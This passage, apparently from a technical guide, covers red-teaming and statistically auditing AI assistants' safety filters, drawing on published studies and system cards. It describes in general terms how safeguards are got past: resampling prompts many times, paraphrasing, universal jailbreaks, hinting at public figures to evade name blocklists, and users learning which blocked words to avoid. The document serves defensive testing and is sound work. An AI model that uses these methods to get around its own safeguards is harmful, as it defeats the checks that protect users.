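Whether an attack succeeded is a separate judgement from how much harm the answer could do. Similarly, in the election test, 13.9 per cent of voting answers contained outdated or wrong information, but only 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. For the assistant, graders can rate severity by what would happen if someone acted on the answer and how much practical help it adds. Ganguli and colleagues asked their crowdworkers for such ratings and saw no clear pattern, so it is better to use graders with written definitions. The report should give the number of failures at each severity level, because an average could hide one set of usable weapons instructions among hundreds of mild insults.

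A record of an attempt should let another person repeat it. The record should include the whole conversation, the date, the model and filter versions, the settings, and whether the tester used the website or the developer interface. It should also include the answer before and after filtering, so that the team can tell the filter's blocks from the model's refusals and calculate the filter's recall. The team should also record every grader's verdict, including any that others overruled.

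Audit records may contain private information. Before publishing their red-team conversations, Ganguli and colleagues used regular expressions to find and remove addresses, phone numbers and similar details, whether the worker or the model had written them. The model had made up some of the addresses, but others were hard to check, so they removed them all.

Reading harmful text for hours can distress testers. Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the content, let them choose topics and encouraged breaks. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with the researchers. In a survey, the reviewers' average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This low rating is encouraging, but it comes from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the work upsetting may have stopped before answering.

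How workers are paid affects their welfare and the quality of their work. Moderation professionals advised the researchers to pay for time instead of a quota, because quotas add stress. The reviewers received an hourly rate, but most of the attackers received a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded quick attacks from a template.

### Red teaming for show, and outside auditors

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning it reassures people without protecting them. All six exercises they examined found problematic behaviour, but none led a company to withhold its model. Only three published examples of the harmful answers, and the companies often described their repairs in too little detail for outsiders to judge. A company could therefore announce that it had red-teamed a model without fixing the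 problems it found.

There are reasonable replies to the charge that red teaming is theatre. Going ahead with a release may be right if the company has fixed the problem, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more than they disclose. They also found that in every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Anthropic's 2022 study is hard to call theatre, since the researchers published nearly all the attacks and used the data to train safer models. Microsoft's report is weaker evidence because it describes a completed repair in only one of its five case studies, the one about an outdated video component.

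The criticism is strongest against audits that can't affect a decision. A team can guard against this by setting in advance the threshold for delaying a launch, naming a person to fix each serious finding, and having someone else repeat the attack after the fix.

Internal testers know the system and can see its logs, but they may hesitate to recommend stopping a launch that their employer wants. Outside testers are freer to recommend stopping a launch but usually have no power to enforce it. Feffer and colleagues suggest mixed teams, with an obligation to disclose what the teams recommended and what the company did. They also cite an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit", because people reveal less about weaknesses when they think someone is checking their compliance. To avoid this, testers and engineers can look for failures together, and a separate reviewer can check later whether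 the company fixed them.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. These commitments are voluntary, and none sets a deadline for the auditors' work.

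According to the headline, the auditors monitor model safety, but in the list of commitments the internal team does this and the auditor's task is undefined. An auditor might attack the models, or might only check that the company has the controls it promised and follows its own standards. The second kind of audit could confirm that a filter exists and that staff review its rules on schedule without ever testing the filter on a harmful answer. A company that wants its auditor to do red teaming should put that in the contract. The contract should also give the auditor access to the public product and the filter's logs, enough time to use them, and the right to publish which harms and languages it didn't test.

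## What the counts from an audit can show

If testers try 1,200 times to get harmful answers from the assistant and succeed 200 times, the audit shows that people who try can get such answers. Like any attack success rate, this result doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive them.

The team needs a random sample of traffic to estimate how often ordinary use produces harm. It needs a search, in which testers follow up whatever seems to work, to find out whether a determined person can produce a particular harm. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated red teaming finds severe failures by shifting towards the prompts that cause them, so its results don't give the probability of failure under any other mix of prompts. Published attack sets have the same limitation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and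 Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two of them with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries.

### No failures in 1,000 answers

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random answers and find none harmful. If the true rate of harm is p and the answers are independent, the chance of a clean sample of n answers is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit for p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

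(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 answers the limit is 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an assistant that gives a million answers a day would give 3,000 harmful ones, thirty times the true number in the running example.

At the true rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 contains no harmful answer about 90 per cent of the time. The team would probably get the same clean result from an assistant ten times safer. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, the team has to read about 30,000 answers (Kaur gives 29,956), which takes 500 hours at a minute each. These figures apply to answers sampled before the output filter. Only about 40 in a million delivered answers are harmful, so the team would have to read about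 75,000 of those for the same chance.

Clean results are more useful for common harms than for rare ones. Kaur compares how likely a clean result is if a model fails at a given rate and if it fails at half that rate. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench and a given rate of 1 per cent, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which makes it good evidence for that rate. With a given rate of one in 10,000, it is only 1.03 times as likely. A clean run of 500 prompts, like the one in which the image generator DALL·E 3 produced no public figures, is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent on prompts of that kind.

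Showing that a change has helped takes even more answers. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent. By the same method, detecting a fall from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 would take roughly 370,000 answers per version. If the change is to filter rules, the team can reduce the work by running the old and new rules on the same stored answers and reading only those that the two sets of rules treat differently.

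### Sampling real traffic

OpenAI samples traffic on a much larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. Another model graded these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and did the same for live traffic after the new model's release. The study did not test a rule-based filter. For GPT-5.4, the grader flagged harassment in 63 of every 100,000 live answers and prohibited self-harm content in about 4.

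OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of model behavior were off by a median factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. That error came mostly from differences between the test set-up and the live service.

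With about 700,000 sampled answers, Williams and colleagues put the threshold for noticing a new kind of misbehaviour at about one in 35,000. The rule of three gives a lower threshold, one in 233,000, because it only concerns the chance of seeing a single case, while they assumed that their audit might need ten cases to recognise a new pattern.

The sample left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts, the developer interface, and users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Someone planning misuse may prefer those routes, and the sample gives no upper bound on harm there. Outside auditors usually have no access to live traffic. When the researchers used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic.

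A smaller team can concentrate its reading on topics where it expects harm. This gives a good estimate of the harm in those topics but very little information about harm elsewhere. Suppose a topic list selects 10,000 of the assistant's million answers, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. A random sample of 1,000 selected answers would contain about 8 harmful ones, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of about 80. The other 20 are among the remaining 990,000 answers. Finding no harmful answers in a random sample of 1,000 from that group would still be consistent with almost 3,000 harmful ones in the whole group.

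### Near-duplicate prompts

The rule of three also assumes that every trial is independent. Testers often write a few seed prompts and generate variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Let m be the number of variants per seed, and ρ the correlation between results from the same seed, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When the team averages its results, each result adds its own variance, plus a fraction ρ of that variance for each of the m − 1 others in its group. The variance of the average is therefore larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

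1 + (m − 1)ρ

This factor is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Kish. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information. For 50 seeds with 20 variants each, or 1,000 prompts:

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | Upper limit if none fails |
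|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 6% |

Kaur warns that using the reduced number this way is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model of the correlated results for published limits. A run with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because its results don't vary. The team has to take ρ from an earlier audit that found some failures, or report the limit for several values of ρ. Adding variants helps little. With ρ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of variants of 50 seeds gives only as much information as 100 independent prompts, so testers should write new seeds instead.

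Several answers to the same prompt are also a group. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers drew five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The figures support a range of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of prompts that led to a failure. Because the card reported failures by prompt, the figures don't give the share of harmful answers, which is closer to what users experience.

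### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A prompt that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, yet an audit that tries it once will almost always record a refusal.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at each step, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When 10,000 answers to each request were sampled randomly, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. The exact figures warrant some caution because a grader that wrongly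 flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce a false success on 63 per cent of requests.

An output filter lowers p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer in 1 per cent of attempts and the filter catches 60 per cent of these answers, independently each time. The user then succeeds in 0.4 per cent of attempts and needs about 173 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, 2.5 times the 69 needed without the filter. That delay is worth having, but a patient user or a simple script will still get through.

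The formula needs the probability for a single prompt, and using an average over many prompts can mislead badly. Suppose one prompt in 100 always works and the others never do. The average success rate is 1 per cent, which the formula turns into a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But repeating a randomly chosen prompt 100 times would succeed only 1 per cent of the time. Real results lie between these extremes. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew three answers per prompt and found that a small group of prompts caused most of the failures, while 81.7 per cent of prompt-model pairs had none. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict from a single answer differed from the majority verdict of 20 answers on about 7.5 per cent of prompts. Using three answers per prompt reduced this to about 5 per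 cent.

Rewording a request can matter more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 plain paraphrases of each request. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28 per cent. An audit that uses only one wording per request can therefore misjudge the risk by several orders of magnitude.

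Measuring a chance of one in 8 million by asking the model repeatedly would take too many queries to be practical. The researchers instead altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, and sampled from this unsafe version. They then weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated asking. It requires the model's weights, so a company that rents its model from a provider can't use it.

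### Hours to a first success

Testers searching for a way through a system's defences adapt each attempt to the result of the last one, so their attempts aren't independent trials. Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. One unsuccessful campaign can still be strong evidence of safety if the expert would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system. Suppose the expert gets through 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. Failure is nine times as likely against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. If the expert instead gets through 85 per cent of acceptable systems, failure is only 1.5 times as likely, which is weak evidence of safety.

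A team can measure how often its testers find a real weakness by giving them a version of the assistant with a known gap, such as a missing rule. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often testers succeed against them.

The hours of expert work needed for a first success are a more practical measure of difficulty than the number of prompts. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found some way around every system's safeguards.

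Averages of these times must include the testers who did not succeed. Suppose ten experts each have up to eight hours. Four succeed, after 1, 3, 5 and 7 hours, and the other six use all eight hours without succeeding. The average for the four is 4 hours, but the whole group spent 64 hours, or 16 hours per success. The median time to succeed is more than eight hours, since fewer than half succeeded.

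The rule of three also works for hours if the chance of success per hour is constant. Testers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which would be consistent with a rate as high as about one per 570 hours. In practice the rate isn't constant, because testers learn, run out of ideas, or get better tools. Once somebody publishes a working method, the next person may need only minutes. Expert hours are most useful for comparing two versions of a filter, with similar testers, the same target and a written definition of success.

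### Failure types that testers haven't seen

When testers do succeed, the repeats among their successes give a rough idea of how much they have missed. Suppose they sort their 200 harmful answers into types by method of attack and harm produced, and 30 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be a new type is 30/200, or 15 per cent. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking.

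The estimate works because the next success will be in almost the same position as one picked at random from the 200. If we set aside a random success, there is a 15 per cent chance that its type is missing from the other 199, because 30 of the 200 were the only success of their type. The next success differs only in having 200 earlier successes to compare with instead of 199. *Forking* (2026) states the exact result that the expected number of types seen once in F + 1 draws, divided by F + 1, equals the expected chance of a new type after F draws.

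The 15 per cent is the estimated chance that the next success will be of a new type. If the 200 successes came from 1,200 attempts, the chance that the next attempt will produce a new type is 30/1,200, or 2.5 per cent. The rule of three gives a rough minimum for the number of undiscovered types, which the estimate alone doesn't give. A type that never appeared in 200 successes probably accounts for less than 1.5 per cent of successes, so a total of 15 per cent suggests at least ten undiscovered types. There could be hundreds, and any of them might be more harmful than every type on the list.

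The estimate is also imprecise. If 15 other types appeared twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 8 to 22 per cent. *A Natural Law of Succession* warns that the method performs poorly on small samples, and a sample of only one success always gives an estimate of 100 per cent.

Good–Turing assumes that the successes are independent draws from one unchanging mix of types. Red-team audits usually break this assumption. Testers who reuse a template, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did, produce many repeats and few new types, so the estimate will be too low for attackers who think differently. Testers told to find something new each time make it too high. *Forking* applied the estimate to how language models continue text and found that it was too low after pooling different contexts. Pooling different testers could have a similar effect.

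The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides the types. If every wording counts as its own type, all 200 successes are unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. The team should therefore define the types before testing, and count repeated uses of one trick by one tester as a single success. It can then track the estimate separately for each method of attack. When a method's estimate falls to a few per cent, the testers will probably learn more by switching to another.

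### Forecasting failures rarer than any in the sample

A sample without a single failure still contains information about failures, because some prompts come closer to causing one than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict the most dangerous prompt in a large deployment from a small test. For each test prompt they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score:

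ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. The researchers take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, predicts a nearly straight line for many distributions. Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, even when n is far larger than the sample.

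A straight line on this plot means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by the same factor. In an invented sample of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a p of about 0.2 per cent, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent, and the worst in a million about 6.5 per cent. An assistant that receives a million prompts a day would then get about one prompt a day with a one in 15 chance of a harmful answer, although the worst prompt in the test had a chance of only about one in 10,000.

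In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions for making each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they went from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

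In that test, p was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other wording. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, and they correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. None of these tests included attackers who adapt, or a deployment where the kinds of request differed from those in the sample.

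Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer, rather than the chance of the fixed sentence, and accurately predicted the worst case on unseen prompts. This was an easy test, though. The unseen set was little more than twice the size of the sample, and the researchers split 7,725 paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request ended up in both.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures without extrapolating, by generating artificial prompts and moving towards severe failures in steps. If 10 per cent of prompts cross a mild threshold, 10 per cent of those cross a stricter one, and 10 per cent of those count as severe, the overall probability is 0.1 per cent. The method needed as few as 200 queries, but the researchers tested it on overlong and repetitive answers, not harmful ones. They also warn that the probabilities apply to their artificial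 prompts and don't estimate how often the failures occur in real use.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) put the straight-line forecast to a harder test, using real user prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word, and the forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. The forecast is accurate only if the scores stay on the line beyond the sample and the sample contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one in a hundred million prompts is of such a kind, a test with a million prompts will almost certainly include none, but ten billion user prompts will include about a hundred.

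Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where the model must not reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, but on the toxic prompts the typical improvement for one small model was only about threefold. They also argue that if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast from common prompts can work. Testers then have to search for the rare prompts directly. OpenAI similarly keeps red teaming alongside its traffic samples because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of one million.

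## Putting the filter and the audit together

A developer who writes the filter before auditing the model has to guess which failures the rules should catch. It is better to audit the model without its filter, write rules for the failures that recur, test the filter by itself, and then audit the whole service with every safeguard switched on.

### The order of work

To audit the bare model, testers switch off the output filter, or let it record matches without blocking anything, and save every harmful answer. Suppose 200 of the 1,200 attempts on the assistant produce harmful answers. Fifty contain a card number, password or phone number in a recognisable format, 30 copy a long passage from a protected text, and 120 are harmful only because of what they mean. The team can write rules for the first 80, but has to leave the other 120 to a classifier or a person.

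Before writing anything, the team should set aside perhaps 30 of these 80 answers for testing. Answers to variants of one prompt should stay in the same group, since otherwise many test answers will be nearly identical to one of the examples.

Testers can test the filter alone by sending text straight to it. It checks each answer in a quarter of a millisecond, so 100,000 stored harmless answers take less than half a minute, and the team can measure false positives after every edit. Testers can also write harmful text that the current model refuses to write, to see whether the rules would catch it, since the next version of the model might write it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using generative models to create varied test cases, which can reveal gaps in coverage.

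In the audit of the whole service, testers use the same product as the public and adapt to what they see. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give these testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the estimate of risk errs on the high side. For a rule filter, that could mean telling testers which rule blocked them.

The team should repeat the audit of the whole service after a major change, such as a new model. After a small change to the rules, the team usually needs only to test the filter alone and rerun the regression set.

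### Why separate and joint tests are both necessary

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts, and the model refuses 900 and writes 100 harmful answers. In a separate test, the filter caught 60 per cent of a set of plainly worded harmful answers. If it caught the same share of these 100, 40 attempts would succeed. But the answers that get past the model's safety training tend to be unusual, and word lists are weakest on unusual answers. If the filter catches only 20 of the 100, 80 attempts succeed, twice the forecast. Testers can discover this only by testing the model and filter together, even when both separate results are correct.

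A joint test by itself can hide a broken component. If the model refuses everything the testers try, the service passes even when the filter is disconnected. The developer may discover this only after switching to a model that refuses less. Plausible-looking totals similarly hid a failure in CASCADE's blocking threshold.

The team can get much of the benefit of both tests from one audit if every component records its decision on every attempt. In the test version of the service, a blocked prompt still goes to the model, and the output filter still checks the answer. The tester sees what a user would see, and the team can use the record to find out what each component would have done without the others.

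The Frontier Model Forum also describes early attempts to use such results to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place. The estimate combines test results with experts' judgements about how many people will try to misuse the system, how skilled they are and how long they will persist. The developer then varies each assumption to see which ones affect the estimate most. If it depends mainly on how soon attackers give up, further tuning of the word list will do little to make the estimate more certain.

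### Using the log to plan the next audit

A correct match in the filter's log often means that a user was trying to get something harmful, so the answers that the same user received next are worth reading. In the running example, the filter correctly flags 60 harmful answers a day. Reading the next three answers delivered to the user after each flag takes three hours at a minute per answer. If 6 of these 180 answers are harmful, the rate is one in 30, compared with about one in 25,000 among all delivered answers. Testers can then start from the six conversations in which real users got past the filter.

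Testers should also check rules that never match and rules whose matches fall suddenly. If a rule never matches, the harm may not occur, but the entry may also contain a typo, or the program may convert the answer to a form that the entry no longer matches. If a rule goes from 40 matches a day to 5 within a week, users may have lost interest, or they may have learned which word to avoid. Testers can look for any new wording that users have switched to.

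Past logs can reveal patterns that live checks miss, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, but keeping full conversations raises privacy concerns. A team could keep a full conversation only if the filter matched something in it, and delete it after a few weeks.

The filter's log has no entries for harms or languages that no rule covers, so the red team should use some of its testing time on parts of the grid with few or no matches.

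### How much a second layer adds

The rules in the running example miss 40 of the day's 100 harmful answers. Suppose the developer adds a classifier that caught 90 per cent of harmful answers in its maker's tests. If it also catches 90 per cent of those 40, only 4 harmful answers a day reach users. This assumes that the answers the rules miss are no harder for the classifier than other harmful answers. If the classifier catches only half of the 40, 20 reach users.

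The number that reach users is

H × a × c

where H is the number of harmful answers, a is the share that the rules miss, and c is the share of *those* that the classifier also misses. The usual mistake is to use the classifier's overall miss rate, b, in place of c.

The overall rate does set a limit, if it holds for the service's own answers. A classifier that really catches 90 of the 100 misses only 10, so at most 10 can get past both layers. If 20 get through, the classifier has caught no more than 80 of the 100, and its maker's figure doesn't apply to this service. In general, the share of harmful answers that get past both layers lies between

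max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

and equals ab if the misses are independent. With a at 40 per cent and b at 10 per cent, the range is 0 to 10 per cent, and independence gives 4 per cent.

The two layers' misses are unlikely to be independent, because the same team often builds both from the same examples, mostly in English. Both may miss an answer in an unusual encoding, or one that is harmful only in light of an earlier message. Three layers that each catch 90 per cent of harmful answers would let through one in 1,000 if their misses were independent. But if 2 per cent of harmful answers are of a kind that all three layers miss, at least one in 50 gets through. A fourth layer of the same sort would not help with those, but a check that reads the whole conversation might.

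An audit can estimate c. The team runs the classifier on the harmful answers that the rules missed, provided it wasn't trained on them. If the classifier catches 84 of 120 and misses 36, c is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 22 to 38 per cent if the answers are independent. The forecast for the assistant is then about 12 harmful answers a day. Users may produce a different mix of failures from the testers, but this estimate is still a better basis for planning than the maker's figure of 90 per cent.

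False positives also add up. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless answers, it flags about 5,000 a day, on top of the 1,000 that the rules flag. Because either layer can block an answer, nearly 6,000 harmless answers a day never reach users.

### Rules that block and rules that route

A rule can also send the answers it matches to a slower, more expensive check that makes the decision, as a topic list does. Answers that don't match go out immediately. The table compares four designs for the assistant. The broad list in the last row is a new one that matches 95 of the 100 harmful answers and 100,000 harmless ones. The figures assume that the classifier's error rates are the same for every kind of answer.

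| Design | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless answers blocked | Answers the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Existing rules block, classifier checks the rest | 96 | 6,000 | 999,000 |
| Existing rules only route | 54 | 5 | 1,060 |
| Broad list only routes | 86 | 500 | 100,000 |

Routing with the broad list stops almost as many harmful answers as the classifier alone, with a tenth of the false positives and a tenth of the computing. With a guard model that takes 10 seconds per answer, the computing falls from about 116 processor-days per day of traffic to about 12. The reduction in false positives would probably be smaller in practice, because harmless answers that match the list resemble harmful ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2 per cent of these harmless answers, the service would block 2,000 of them instead of 500.

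The existing rules are a poor choice for routing because the 40 harmful answers they miss never reach the classifier. Routing rules need high recall and can match many harmless answers, since the next check clears most of them, whereas blocking rules need high precision because nothing corrects their mistakes. One list rarely does both jobs well, so a developer can use a short list to block unmistakable cases, such as a known leaked password, and a much longer list for routing.

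*Deep Ignorance* tested both uses of a list on training data rather than a model's outputs. In the routing version, any document with two or more of the list's 6,178 terms went to a classifier. The rest stayed in the training set without further review, including about 92 per cent of the 410 million documents in the main training stage. Building and running the whole pipeline took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

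The researchers could use a very broad list because the classifier checked the documents it selected. They kept a term if papers on potentially dangerous biology accounted for at least 40 per cent of its appearances in their labelled papers, so most of a term's appearances could be in harmless papers. In the final training stage, the list selected 9.36 per cent of documents, and the classifier returned nearly half of them to the training set.

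The researchers also trained models on data after removing every document the list selected. Scores on two tests of potentially dangerous biology averaged 39.7 per cent without filtering, 29.9 per cent when the list blocked documents outright, and 30.5 per cent when it only routed them. Scores on general tests averaged 56.1 per cent without filtering, 55.5 per cent with blocking, and 57.4 per cent with routing. Differences of a point or two could be chance, but routing clearly lowered the biology scores almost as much as blocking did.

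That result may not carry over to outputs. A model learns little from one dangerous document that the classifier wrongly returns to a training set of millions, but a user will read a harmful answer that it wrongly clears. The researchers also set the classifier to remove anything that scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would probably block far too many answers in an assistant.

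### DALL·E 3: how early use changed the safeguards

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a full cycle of testing and repair for an image generator. The system is no longer current, but few developers have published figures for separate parts of a pipeline. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, could refuse a user's request or rewrite it as a detailed prompt for the generator, removing the names of public figures. A classifier checked the user's messages, and blocklists checked text. Image classifiers checked the finished pictures, which the blocklists did not cover.

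OpenAI gave an early version to a small group of users and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. About 3,500 images, or just under 2.6 per cent, showed public figures. Some of the prompts named no one, so a list of names couldn't have caught them. For example, a request for "a famous pop-star" could produce a recognisable person. Outside red teamers found the same weakness and could get a particular person's image by hinting at who it was.

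OpenAI responded by extending the blocklist of public figures and adding refusals. It also added a classifier that removed images of public figures after the system generated them. Only the classifier could deal with prompts that named nobody. Users could also request sexual or violent pictures by replacing forbidden words with ordinary ones, which OpenAI took as evidence that checking prompts was not enough.

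To measure the effect, OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts asking for images of public figures. A face classifier, GPT-4 and human reviewers then checked the results. Public figures appeared in 2.5 per cent of the early version's images and in none of the launch version's. The early rate is low for prompts of this kind, presumably because that version already had some safeguards. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, because at the early rate even 250 independent images would all be free of public figures less than once in 500 tries.

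The launch version also received 500 prompts from early users that OpenAI had found likely to produce public figures:

| Outcome | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused | 29.0% |
| The user got an image without a public figure | 36.5% |
| The user got an image with a public figure | About 0.7% |

These prompts were closer to real use, and a few still got through. The size of the improvement is unknown because there is no figure for the early version on the same prompts.

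The shares also depend on the order of the components. ChatGPT acted first, so the image component received only 66.2 per cent of the prompts and refused 44 per cent of those. If the image component had acted first, its share might have been larger and ChatGPT's smaller. OpenAI reports no separate result for the blocklist, and some of the images that showed no public figure may have been harmless only because ChatGPT had removed a name, so it's impossible to tell whether the longer blocklist added anything to the refusals, the rewriting and the output classifier.

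Together, the two components refused nearly 63 per cent of these prompts. Many of the prompts didn't explicitly ask for a public figure, so some of the refusals probably affected people with harmless requests. OpenAI didn't report how many, but it could have measured this by testing similar prompts that ought to succeed.

### OpenAI's image safeguards in 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a simpler arrangement and doesn't mention a blocklist. A language model checks each request against the policy before it reaches the image generator. A second model, trained to reason about the policy and the user's intent, then checks the text and any uploaded images, and later the finished picture. In Images 2.0, a set of OpenAI's safety classifiers did the first check. The company may still use word lists somewhere, but models that interpret the request and the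 picture now do the checks that DALL·E 3's blocklists once helped with.

OpenAI tested the complete system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For the Sunburst model, 77.0 per cent of prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9 per cent, and 1.09 per cent led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The rate of unsafe images was 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0, but the difference is not statistically significant. These rates are not comparable with DALL·E 3's 0.7 per cent, which covered only public figures and came from different prompts.

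The results by category show which part of the system each kind of harm depends on:

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The safeguards blocked about 170 sexual-content prompts for every unsafe image that got through, so a fault in them would matter a great deal, but they blocked fewer than four wrongdoing prompts per unsafe image. A team that looked only at the total of 1.09 per cent would miss both facts. The ratios only approximate the filter's recall, because the system blocked some prompts before generating an image, and some of those images might have been safe.

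These rates apply only to prompts written to cause failures. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the November announcement of the next version, people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million would produce 4,000 unsafe images a week.

### China's keyword libraries and question banks

OpenAI chose its own tests, but China has a national standard that recommends how large the word lists and test sets should be and what counts as a pass. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers generative AI services for the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped draft it.

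The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting violence, and nine concern discrimination. The others include infringing copyright, harming someone's health, exposing private information and giving unreliable answers. An appendix of reference methods describes what a provider should prepare:

| Resource | Minimum size | Minimum per risk | Updates |
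|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each core-values risk, 100 for each type of discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions that test generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each core-values or discrimination risk, 20 for each other risk | Monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each core-values or discrimination risk | Monthly |
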